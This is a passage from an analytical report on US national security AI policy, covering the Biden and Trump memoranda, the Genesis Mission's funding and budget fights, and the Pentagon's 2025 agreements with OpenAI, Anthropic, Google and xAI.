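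The plan provides no new money and sets no dollar figure or deadline for any of its actions. It directs agencies toward existing programs, such as research grants and the CHIPS Act's semiconductor subsidies. A hearing paper from the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), lists spending that followed, including up to $100 million from the National Science Foundation for a network of laboratories that scientists can run remotely with AI. The foundation also committed $75 million to an Allen Institute for AI project to build open models for science, and the chipmaker Nvidia added $77 million.

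The Allen Institute project shows how the plan's priorities work in practice. The government supplied slightly less than half of the money, a private research institute does the work, and the models will be open to everyone. This arrangement is close to industrial policy and very different from a secret weapons program. The sums are small for a plan that promises an industrial revolution, although the plan relies on private companies for most of the spending.

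### Trump's memorandum and the power of vendors

Trump returned to military language in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary, which fits the reading of AI as a superweapon well. But its orders are mostly about buying commercial AI faster. Agencies must give national security staff access to the most advanced frontier models "without delay" and update their procurement rules within 120 days so they can bring in models from several vendors. Trump wanted to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to soldiers and intelligence officers.

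The president complained that ordinary customers had better AI tools than his own intelligence agencies. In a weapons program, by contrast, the government gets the best version first, and often nobody else gets it at all.

Agencies are expected to favor commercial and open-source products. As an exception, an agency may customize a commercial product or develop AI itself if security or the nature of a mission makes existing commercial products unsuitable. In principle, this exception could cover a frontier model.

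In its most forceful provision, the memorandum requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no vendor can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, prevent its use, or materially change it without federal knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* called this the most striking part and linked it to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

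How much control this gives the government depends on how agencies carry it out. If a model runs on the company's own servers, the company can always switch it off, and a contract only lets the government penalize it for doing so. To prevent a shutoff, an agency would have to run a copy of the model on computers it controls. That would bring the government closer to the control that the superweapon reading predicts, though the company would still own the model and sell it to others. The provision also fits the procurement reading, because a military wants any equipment it buys to keep working even if the manufacturer opposes a war.

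To enforce the provision, agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, even where those companies are only subcontractors. Agencies can terminate for default if the company failed to perform, or for the government's own reasons, known as termination for convenience. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

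Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), an alert for the law firm's clients, described the offense in this clause as conduct inconsistent with administration policy and advised AI providers to watch for new contract requirements based on the memorandum's policies. The clause's wording is somewhat narrower, because the conduct must be repeated and must conflict with the policies in this one memorandum. But those policies range from reliability to free speech and ideological bias, so officials have a lot of room to decide what counts as a conflict.

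Trump's memorandum penalizes a company by ending its contract, which makes sense only if other vendors offer something nearly as good. Sacks argued in 2025 that the leading models were converging, and the waivers cover cases where no close substitute exists. If a company had built a decisive weapon, ending its contract would deprive the government of the weapon and leave the company free to sell it to someone else. A government that believed one company was about to build an unbeatable system would want the power to take it over, which the memorandum doesn't provide.

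The memorandum's plans for computing are more ambitious. Kratsios's office and the White House budget office had 90 days to write a roadmap for giving national security agencies enough computing power. It should include new high-security facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale", along with a test range for AI, "subject to the availability of appropriations". The government would need facilities like these either to train its own frontier models or to run commercial models on classified data. The roadmap would show which use officials had in mind, particularly if it gave the size of the facilities.

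Trump also offered the companies more protection than Biden did. Agencies were to form partnerships with "willing" firms and could help them check their staff, test their defenses and secure their data centers. The memorandum lists distillation as one danger, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers and so copies some of that model's ability without stealing the weights. The looser superweapon reading predicts this kind of concern. But companies can decline the help and manage their own security, which is evidence against that reading.

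Reactions to the memorandum differed mainly over safeguards. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum supports constitutional rights and privacy in words only. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco assessed the memorandum favorably and welcomed its plans to update military AI policies and hire more technical experts.

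Trump kept commanders and agency heads responsible for civil liberties and banned unlawful surveillance, as supporters can point out, but the privacy group is right about the mechanism. He rescinded Biden's memorandum and its "associated guidance", which prohibited some uses and required yearly inventories, and told officials to write a new policy within 90 days. He said it should resemble the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. The strength of the safeguards therefore depends on a policy that hadn't been written when he signed.

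A Chinese study, Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), describes a larger change. It considers the memorandum together with the order on frontier models that Trump had signed three days earlier, and concludes that his policy had moved from deregulating the industry to drawing it into national security. This is a reasonable description of Trump's record, since his Action Plan had put deregulation first. The change looks smaller when Biden's record is included, because he had already told agencies to protect AI companies from spies and buy their products for national security work.

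Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days and then review it every year. This order caused the most heated argument. Crowell & Moring warned that the update could radically change the American approach to warfare with AI. Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked the Pentagon how it would balance rapid adoption against the risk that adversaries would manipulate these weapons into causing friendly fire or killing civilians. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued that only the directive's definitions needed updating, because people could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

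CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* weighs the memorandum's strengths and gaps and discusses what lawmakers should do next. Five days after Trump signed the memorandum, a Senate committee approved rules that emphasize human judgment and responsibility while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In this debate, AI is a component of drones and missiles. Both sides assume the military will use it, and neither side's argument depends on whether AGI is near.

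### Deadlines and classified annexes

Biden signed his memorandum 88 days before he left office. Only two of its deadlines fell in that time, one at 30 days for setting up the procurement working group and one at 45 days for forming a coordination group of chief AI officers. The 90-day tasks fell due on January 22, 2025, two days after Trump's inauguration, and the rest came later. By then Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, the broader Biden order that supplied many of the memorandum's definitions. That order had also required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. A state preparing to take control of AI would have had good reason to keep requiring those reports.

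The memorandum required agencies to report to the president on their work within 270 days and then every year for at least five more years. The first reports were due on July 21, 2025, two days before Trump published the Action Plan. Because the reports went to the White House, the public can't use them to check which deadlines the agencies met. Trump rescinded the memorandum less than 20 months after it was issued, before the second reports were due.

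One of Biden's orders clearly survived into Trump's second term. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, he told it to serve as the industry's main contact for testing, to evaluate the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons, and to make voluntary agreements with companies. Biden had given the institute nearly the same duties, so Trump's team evidently wanted the testing to continue even though it disliked the word "safety".

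Trump's memorandum set deadlines for 11 tasks. Four were due on September 3, 2026: the autonomous weapons directive, the new governance policy, the computing roadmap and a classified annex. The other seven were due on October 3 and included the procurement changes, the security partnerships, shared methods for testing AI and a training curriculum. Agencies also had to begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts.

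It is unclear how many of these deadlines the agencies met. The weapons directive should be the easiest to check, because the Pentagon published the current version in 2023. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* confirmed that Trump wanted the update by early September, but whether the Pentagon finished on time is uncertain. Officials could complete several of the other tasks, including the annex, on time without anyone outside the government knowing.

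AGI does not appear in the public text of either memorandum, but both have classified annexes, so its absence shows only what the two presidents were willing to publish. Biden's annex covers matters such as countering adversaries' use of AI, and it evidently contains orders, because agencies had to report on their responses to it. Trump said only that his concerns "sensitive national security issues". Either annex could discuss AGI or plan for a state takeover of a leading company. However, presidents often attach classified annexes to national security directives, so their existence doesn't make such plans more likely.

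### Priorities and effort

| | Biden's memorandum (2024) | AI Action Plan (2025) | Trump's memorandum (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who builds frontier AI** | Private companies | Private companies | Private companies; agencies may develop their own AI where commercial products won't do |
| **Who pays** | Investors; agencies work within existing appropriations | Investors; the plan carries no money of its own | Investors; agencies pay as customers, within existing appropriations |
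| **Who controls it** | The developers; testing is voluntary | The developers, who may publish their models; the Pentagon seeks priority on computing in an emergency | The developers, but no vendor may disable a system the military depends on |
| **AGI or superintelligence** | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| **Deadlines** | 30 to 540 days, nearly all after Biden left office | None | 90 or 120 days |
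| **Classified annex** | Yes | None mentioned | Due within 90 days |

Directives are good evidence of priorities because a president has to choose what to include. Biden and Trump disagreed about immigration, regulation and much else, yet both left frontier AI under private ownership, so this looks like settled policy rather than one president's preference. Trump's directives dropped Biden's visa provisions and detailed safeguards, and added a concern about vendors that might refuse an order.

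Directives are poor evidence of effort, since a president can give an order without providing the staff or money to carry it out. In 2022 the Pentagon chose an office to oversee its responsible use of AI. In July 2025 the Action Plan directed the Pentagon to keep refining its guidance on responsible AI, which is the kind of work such an office does. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the office had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. The vacancies don't show that the administration's other orders also went understaffed, since an administration in a hurry to adopt AI may care less about filling oversight jobs than about buying software.

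## The Genesis Mission and its money

The Genesis Mission is the federal initiative since 2024 that most resembles a government program to build AI. Trump created it by executive order on November 24, 2025, and put the Energy Department in charge. A year later it had a director, a computing platform and a first group of 297 research projects. Trump compared it to the atomic bomb project, and officials have attached large sums of money to it, so outsiders can check how much the government will spend.

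In the order, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order: Launching the Genesis Mission* reproduces in full, Trump wrote that the country needed a historic effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He didn't promise to match that project's cost or propose that the government own the results. The Manhattan Project was meant to produce a weapon, while Trump defined Genesis as an effort to speed up "the application of AI for transformative scientific discovery". AI is meant to help produce things like new materials, reactors and chips, and the order never mentions AGI.

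### The platform and the goal

Trump told the Energy Department to build the American Science and Security Platform, largely by connecting resources that federal laboratories already have. The department runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and Trump described the government's scientific datasets as the largest such collection in the world. For each major field of science, the department is to add foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. It is also to provide AI agents that can plan and carry out research steps, and laboratories where robots run experiments.

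Suppose a chemist wants a substitute for a rare metal. A model trained on decades of federal measurements proposes several hundred compounds, and supercomputer simulations rule out most of them. An agent plans experiments on the rest, a robotic laboratory makes and tests the samples, and the results go back into the model's training data. Today, people at different institutions often do these steps, with data in incompatible formats. Connecting the steps could save years even if the models never got much smarter.

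Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science and the director of Genesis, told a House committee in December 2025 that the department had already built workflows in which supercomputers conduct experiments and act on the results. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that he also called data "the heart of the equation" and wanted to prepare it one discipline at a time. Eleven months later, he said that getting old datasets ready for AI still required a huge amount of work (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

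The order gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one of them. The department came up with 26 challenges, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by IFP, a Washington think tank. Wilkinson counts the unveiling of the platform among the mission's first-year achievements.

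The mission's best-known goal, to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, comes from an Energy Department press release, not the order. That works out to growth of about 7 percent a year, which would be remarkable but is far from an intelligence explosion. It would also be hard to verify, because there is no agreed measure of scientific productivity. The number of published papers, for example, could double just because AI made papers easier to write.

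Gil gave the House committee four measures of success: computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, the problem-solving ability of the models, and how many scientists adopt them. The department could do well on all four without making science twice as productive, because they mostly measure what scientists have to work with. IFP recommends that Congress support the mission only once its concrete goals are clear.

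Trump left funding almost entirely to Congress. He made the order or parts of it subject to appropriations seven times. One is the standard clause at the end of most executive orders, but the other six apply to particular tasks, including demonstrating the platform. As Zhang noted, the order itself commits no funding.

### Which sums were new

The figures that officials and companies have since announced for Genesis add up to more than $8 billion, but they are of very different kinds and some probably overlap.

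| Date | Sum | Purpose | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| **July 2025** | $265 million | AI at the Energy Department, including its nuclear weapons agency | New, but Congress provided it before Genesis existed |
| **December 2025** | $320 million | First awards, largely to national laboratories | Partly new, partly relabeled |
| **March 2026** | $293 million | Call for research proposals | Offered by existing Energy Department offices |
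| **April 2026** | $1.2 billion | AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | Requested; both chambers rejected it |
| **July 2026** | More than $5 billion | Contributions from over 15 agencies | Pledged from agencies' own resources |
| **October 2026** | $159 million | 12 larger research projects | Awarded, probably under the March call |
| **November 2026** | $2.5 billion | Computing, model access and other help from partners | Pledged by industry |

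The clearest new money came before the order, in the July 2025 budget law. Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million to work toward "self-improving" AI models for science, mainly by cleaning up scientific data, and gave the weapons agency another $115 million. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, credited the law with helping to start Genesis.

The department announced its first $320 million in awards that December. Zhang found that they seemed to combine new initiatives with programs already planned, because the department had opened the competition for some of them in 2024, under Biden. Presidential initiatives are often launched this way because it is quick. But the department didn't separate the old programs from the new ones, so the $320 million doesn't show how much Trump's order added.

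Two of the awards did fund the platform's core. Four national laboratories shared $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which will distribute models and data to researchers. Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois received $30 million for a consortium to build scientific AI models.

The March call was more clearly a new competition. *The Genesis Mission*, a New Jersey Institute of Technology notice for its researchers, gives the total as $293,760,000 and lists six Energy Department offices behind the call, including those for nuclear energy and environmental cleanup. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that teams could apply for a Phase I award of $500,000 to $750,000 or a Phase II award of $6 million to $15 million over three years.

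E&E News reported in *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* that the department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. About one application in 18 therefore succeeded. The Department of Energy (2026) emphasized that the response came from all 50 states, which will probably help the department when it asks Congress for more money.

On October 8 the department announced $159 million for 12 Phase II projects. The awards average about $13 million each, which fits the terms of the March call, so the money probably comes out of the $293 million. If the awards run for three years, the average project would get about $4.4 million a year, which is generous for a university research group but would make little difference to a company training frontier models.

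In July Michael Kratsios announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments, the largest figure and the hardest to interpret. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) doesn't divide the sum by agency or year, and it describes the contributions as research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities. An agency that already planned to study childhood cancer with AI could presumably count that research toward the total.

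Kratsios told the House Science Committee on July 22 that the $5 billion would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). The pledge therefore changes what agencies will spend research money on, which has consequences for scientists, but it doesn't add $5 billion to research funding. E&E News called it one of the clearest signs so far that the administration was steering science funding toward AI.

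Industry partners had pledged $2.5 billion by November 2026, according to Wilkinson. Their contributions include computing time, access to models, and tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill for use. These contributions could cost the companies well below $2.5 billion if they value them at the prices they charge customers. The companies also benefit because Genesis aims to train tens of thousands of scientists and engineers to use AI, many of whom may keep using the products they learned on.

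Still, $2.5 billion is about four times the department's first awards and its March call combined. Unlike the Manhattan Project, which paid its contractors, Genesis is getting a large share of its resources from them. Gil said the Genesis consortium had grown from about 40 organizations in July to about 70 by November. Trump told the energy secretary to write clear policies on who may own, license and sell inventions from the mission. Partners can therefore hope to gain rights to useful inventions, as they could under an ordinary industrial policy.

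### The fight over the 2027 budget

The administration eventually asked Congress for a large sum. In late 2025 the Energy Department created an office for AI and quantum technology. Cho, a reporter for *Science*, found researchers worried that officials would build the new office from pieces of the Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences. The Office of Science has a budget of about $8.2 billion and pays for work ranging from biofuels to particle physics. One observer warned that the department couldn't "abandon the rest of science".

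The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 partly confirmed those fears. The largest sum it included for Genesis was $1.2 billion for the new office, which would coordinate Genesis and all the department's other work on AI and quantum information. APS News (2026) reported that the money would come from the infrastructure act that Biden signed in 2021 and would help pay for supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories. Congress had therefore already provided the money for something else.

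The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* proposed $7.14 billion for the Office of Science, a cut of $1.1 billion, or 13 percent. The administration also proposed adding about as much for AI and quantum computing as it cut from other science. Funding for all the offices under Gil would therefore have risen by only $116 million, to $8.38 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*.

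Much of the cut would have fallen on research grants. According to a statement on the website of AAU, an association of leading research universities, the Office of Science's major research programs would have lost $890 million, or 34 percent. Research funding would have dropped from $189 million to $90 million in high energy physics, and from $466 million to $293 million in materials science and engineering. Fusion was the only major discipline whose basic research would not have been cut.

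Biological and environmental research faced the deepest cut, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The administration wanted to close a facility that measures atmospheric radiation and end most of the program's data management for earth and environmental sciences. These plans are hard to reconcile with Gil's view that data is the most important part of Genesis. AI models for climate or soil science need new measurements, as well as old ones stored in a usable form.

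The request also left out the American Science Cloud, as APS News pointed out, although the department calls it the cornerstone of the platform's infrastructure. Officials may have thought computing power was the more urgent shortage. According to Liu, Gil had been especially vocal about a gap in the government's AI supercomputing capacity. But supercomputers are useful for many kinds of science, so buying them without the software meant to connect the mission's researchers would have only partly supported Genesis.

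House and Senate appropriators both declined to give the AI and quantum office its $1.2 billion. The House bill would give the Office of Science $8.525 billion, which is $125 million more than in 2026 by the House Appropriations Committee's calculation. The committee's *FY27 Energy Water Bill Summary* lists Genesis among the things the increase would support. In November, Senate appropriators proposed up to $467.8 million for Genesis work across three Energy Department offices.

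Lawmakers seem to like Genesis but not the president's plan to pay for it. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, expressed enthusiasm for the mission at the December 2025 hearing but warned that cuts to the Energy Department would hurt it. Congress would fund AI within the existing science programs and keep the rest of those programs going. The Senate figure is a ceiling, so the department could spend less.

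In late November 2026, neither bill had become law. The department and its laboratories were operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap measure due to expire on December 11, and Wilkinson noted that lawmakers would have less than two weeks after Thanksgiving to agree on a final bill. The outcome also matters for the $5 billion pledge, because the NSF and NASA would have to meet their Genesis commitments from whatever they receive. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, reported that senators, unlike the House, wanted modest increases for the NSF and for NASA's science programs.

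Gil told Wilkinson that a lack of funding was limiting the mission's impact, and that he had no bigger priority than Congress. He called Genesis a "decade-long endeavor" and said lawmakers needed to make it their own. The original Manhattan Project took about three years, and its leaders hid its purpose from most of Congress. Gil has to hold demonstrations for congressional committees and wait for their decisions, like the head of any other science program.

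### The charge that Genesis took money from other research

Many physicists believe that Genesis has already taken money from them. *Support for research in nuclear physics*, a petition from nuclear physicists, says the department told researchers to expect most nuclear physics research budgets to fall by a third in fiscal 2026. The signers were surprised because Congress had funded nuclear physics generously that year. They attributed the expected cuts to how the department interpreted Congress's instruction to favor operating research facilities, and to the lack of a dedicated appropriation for Genesis.

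The second explanation is plausible. Congress finished the 2026 energy spending act after Trump launched Genesis, and he signed it on January 23, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*. If the act set aside nothing for the mission, the department had to pay for new awards from general program budgets or leftover money from the 2025 law. The December awards included research that combined computing with nuclear science and high energy physics, so some physics money may have stayed in the field but gone to different researchers.

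Other changes added to the suspicion. *Energy Department merges nuclear and particle physics programs, unsettling researchers* (Cho, 2026) reported in March that the Office of Science would combine the two programs. A merger can save administrative costs, but it also makes each field's budget harder for outsiders to track.

Zhang (2026) interviewed Gil that November and reported in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that he had disputed accounts of his office diverting research funds to Genesis.

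The disagreement may depend partly on what "diverting" means. If it means moving money out of an account where Congress had put it, the petition doesn't show that this happened. The instruction about facilities could explain some of the cut by itself, since running an accelerator for more hours costs money that would otherwise pay for researchers. The charge is much stronger if "diverting" means that AI proposals now win money that other research would have received. The department could settle much of the dispute by publishing how much each program contributed to the Genesis awards.

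The trade is clearer for 2027, because the administration openly proposed it. It also wanted to cut the NSF from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. Asad Ramzanali, chief of staff of the White House science office under Biden, told Liu that the $293 million call was a good idea but that he worried about it alongside such cuts. He pointed out that the NSF had spent decades funding the research that led to modern AI, and that future advances might come from biologists or mathematicians as well as AI researchers.

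This shift in funding is evidence about the administration's beliefs. Trump's team was willing to give up a good deal of physics and environmental science for AI, but it did not propose to give up much outside the science budget for it. If officials thought Genesis would decide the country's survival, they would have had reason to seek money from larger parts of the federal budget first.

### What the projects build

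In practice, the projects that received Genesis awards in October 2026 are specialized scientific tools, although the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) applies Trump's new label to them.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, leads a project to build a digital twin, or accurate computer model, of its fusion demonstration machine, SPARC. Fusion machines have to confine a gas far hotter than the center of the sun, and a bad choice of settings can end an experiment or damage equipment. A fast and accurate twin would let operators test many settings before using one on the real machine. This would be close to industrial policy, since the government would be helping a private firm reach the market sooner.

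A team at the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold. RNA is a molecule that carries genetic instructions and does many other jobs in cells, and its folded shape affects what it does. AI models can learn to predict these shapes from enough examples, but scientists know the structures of relatively few RNA molecules. The team hopes better predictions will help people engineer hardier crops and useful microbes. The project will mainly produce data, which other researchers and companies could use to train their own models.

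The University of California, Irvine leads a third project, on geothermal energy. Its system uses several AI agents to map underground reservoirs and decide how to manage them. Drilling is expensive and nobody can see the rock, so better predictions could save a lot of money. Even if the system excelled at this, it could not do unrelated work such as writing a legal brief or planning a military campaign.

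The closest thing to AGI research in Genesis is probably the Argonne consortium, which aims to build "self-improving" models for several scientific and engineering fields. The term recalls the rapid take-off that David Sacks dismissed, but it could also describe a much more limited process, such as a model that proposes a material, receives the laboratory's result and uses it to make a better proposal. Most of what Congress funded under this heading in 2025 was data cleaning.

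The computers are a stronger reason to see Genesis as a path to AGI. Trump's order calls for machines that can support "large-scale model training", and the government could use them to train a general-purpose model if it decided not to leave that to companies. The Argonne and Oak Ridge supercomputers would make this more feasible. However, the department hasn't announced a plan to train such a model, and Congress has declined to fund the office that was supposed to receive the money.

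Gil himself has described the mission in modest terms. In remarks that AIP reported, he said "AI is a tool" and that the department was pursuing Genesis to do better science, not out of love for AI.

### The case from the weapons laboratories

Gil has also made much more dramatic claims. He told the House committee in December 2025 that AI models could do some work 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 times faster than traditional systems. He argued that an adversary that changed its way of doing science first would be 1,000 times better rather than 10 percent better. In April 2026 he warned of "strategic surprise" that a country might not recover from. These statements resemble the superweapon reading, except that the decisive advantage would come from science done with AI.

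The speedups are real for some calculations, but a whole research program doesn't speed up by the same factor. If simulations take up a tenth of a five-year project, making them 1,000 times faster saves about six months, because the team still has to build equipment, run tests and wait for materials. The platform includes robotic laboratories because they could shorten some of these other steps. The department's own target is to double productivity in ten years, which suggests that it doesn't expect a 1,000-fold gain overall.

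Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues instead that AI will help a country overtake others if it spreads the technology most effectively through its research and production, not simply if it has the best frontier systems. Genesis fits this theory fairly well because it gives tools and training to scientists in many fields, but the cuts to other research fit it poorly because laboratories that have closed can't adopt AI.

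The security case is more convincing for actual weapons. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) designs and maintains US nuclear warheads. Since explosive testing stopped in 1992, its laboratories have relied heavily on supercomputer simulations to judge whether aging warheads still work. The laboratories have decades of secret test data that no company can buy, so a model trained on it could do things that a commercial model can't. Within a week or so of Trump's order, the NNSA had asked outsiders for ideas on "transformational AI capabilities for national security".

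Three of the 18 challenges that Kratsios announced in July 2026 directly involve nuclear weapons or materials. In one, the NNSA and the Pentagon will use AI agents and simulation to more quickly design, test and certify parts for conventional and nuclear weapons, such as large metal castings and forgings. Another would automate the testing of new materials for the nuclear stockpile. The third is about nuclear forensics, in which scientists trace material or bomb debris to its source. Faster forensics could strengthen deterrence, because a country that knows it can be identified has more reason not to give a bomb to terrorists.

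These uses could matter a great deal because replacing an old component can take years of testing, and finishing sooner would let the country repair or modify its arsenal sooner. The 2027 budget request would have cut the Office of Science by 13 percent and increased funding for the NNSA by 12 percent, according to AIP's *The Week of April 20, 2026* (2026). Most of the NNSA's budget pays for warheads, factories and other work unrelated to AI, however, so the increase is stronger evidence of support for nuclear weapons than for Genesis.

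Some of the most important work may also be secret, so the public list of projects could understate the military part of Genesis. Trump's order covers national security sites and classified data, and a weapons laboratory wouldn't publish details of a model trained on warhead tests. But the military work that officials have described would use AI to improve nuclear weapons, which the government already owns and controls. Someone could consider that work essential to national security while believing that AGI is decades away.

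## What the Pentagon bought from the frontier AI companies

The Pentagon could pay for an AI crash program far more easily than the Energy Department, because its budget is close to $1 trillion a year and Congress doesn't vote on each contract it signs. In June and July 2025, the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and committed about $2 million to each company at signing.

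### The 2025 awards

The first agreement, with OpenAI, appears in the Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), one of the Pentagon's daily contract lists. Trump gave the Defense Department this second name by executive order in 2025. OpenAI was to develop prototypes for both "warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means ordinary administrative work. Four weeks later, the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) listed nearly identical agreements with Anthropic, Google's public sector subsidiary and AIQ Phase LLC, apparently the company through which xAI took its award. The Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 from its research budget for each of the four agreements.

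The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI, made the awards. In its July announcement, CDAO (2025) said it wanted the companies' help to develop "agentic AI workflows" and called its approach "commercial-first". Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* explains agentic AI with the example of planning a vacation, where a chatbot can suggest hotels but an agent could book one with the traveler's credit card. A military agent might collect reports from several bases, draft an order for spare parts and send it to the right officer for approval.

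The companies described the work rather differently from the Pentagon. OpenAI barely mentioned warfighting, which was prominent in the Pentagon's description of the same agreement. It cited health care for service members and their families, purchasing data and cyber defense, and required every use to follow its usage policies. According to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*, Anthropic would work with Pentagon teams to tune its models' outputs on department data, while Google would supply access to its AI chips and to isolated computing systems authorized for top secret work.

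The Pentagon's notices gave July 2026 as the estimated completion date. In June 2025, Breaking Defense (2025) contrasted this short schedule with other big Pentagon technology contracts, which often spread their announced totals over many years. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million on OpenAI in about a year, it would have been spending unusually quickly for a contract of that size.

HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a procurement database's entry for the OpenAI agreement, shows that the Pentagon extended the agreement to June 2027. When officials last changed the entry, on March 31, 2026, the agreement was more than nine months old. Its potential value had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999, and the total obligated was still $2.0 million. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, the entry for Anthropic, shows the same $2.0 million and a term ending in July 2027, but nobody had updated it since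 August 2025.

These entries may be incomplete. The Pentagon keeps poor records of agreements of this kind, and some payments for the same models go through other companies. According to CDAO's announcement, staff could already use many of the latest models through an Army service powered by the company Ask Sage, and through larger data platforms such as Palantir's Maven Smart System. If the Pentagon pays Palantir for a platform and Palantir pays an AI company for the model inside it, that money won't appear under the AI company's prototype agreement.

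### What the agreements provide

All four awards are "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from the standard rules for federal contracts. NASA first used them in the 1950s. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026), technology companies like these agreements because every term is negotiable, including rights to data and inventions, and because the companies avoid much of the paperwork that proves a price is fair.

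The main attraction of these agreements is that, since a 2016 defense act, the Pentagon has been able to move a successful prototype directly into production without holding another competition. Officials usually begin by describing a problem, companies pitch solutions in short papers and demonstrations, and several of them get money for prototypes. A company whose prototype works can then receive a long-term deal while competitors have little chance to bid or protest, so even a small first payment can be worth a great deal to the company that gets it. Frank Kendall, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, told the Bulletin that such agreements are also well suited to sweetheart deals.

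The Pentagon made about 7,400 of these agreements in 2024, worth $18 billion in total, or an average of roughly $2.4 million each. The agreements with the four AI companies were slightly smaller than average in the money obligated at signing.

A news organization sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, which show more clearly what the Pentagon wanted. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), all four companies agreed to provide access to their best language models and to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy. They would also hold briefings on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, and take part in tabletop exercises, in which officials and engineers talk through an imagined crisis. In return, the Pentagon could give them test data and briefings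 on its missions and threats.

In one provision, the companies agreed to forecast the risks of coming models so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise". Darío Gil used nearly the same phrase when he defended the Genesis Mission. This provision fits the looser superweapon reading, because a government that feared a sudden leap in AI would want such forecasts. But the Pentagon relied on the companies to provide them, and Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products.

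The released terms don't include payment for training a new frontier model, government ownership of a model's weights, or a government veto over its release. This evidence isn't conclusive, because many pages are heavily redacted, including the descriptions of some later deliverables. But a hidden training program is unlikely because the sums are small. OpenAI raised $40 billion from investors in March 2025, which is 200 times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement and about 20,000 times what the Pentagon obligated.

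The Pentagon could have negotiated for a share of the technology or early control over new models, because it used a flexible form of agreement, the other transaction agreement. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that in an ordinary commercial purchase, a vendor doesn't have to give the government broader rights than its other customers get. Other transaction agreements have no such default, and according to Lawfare, the parties' rights depend on how they structure the deal. The public dispute, however, was about which uses the companies could forbid.

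The Pentagon may also have asked for a model that rarely refuses requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that one released document called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. OpenAI maintains that the document was an early Pentagon draft, and that it rejected the language and the Pentagon agreed to remove it. Fortune (2026) reported a similar concession that February, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the government was willing to let the company build its own "safety stack", or layers of safeguards around the model.

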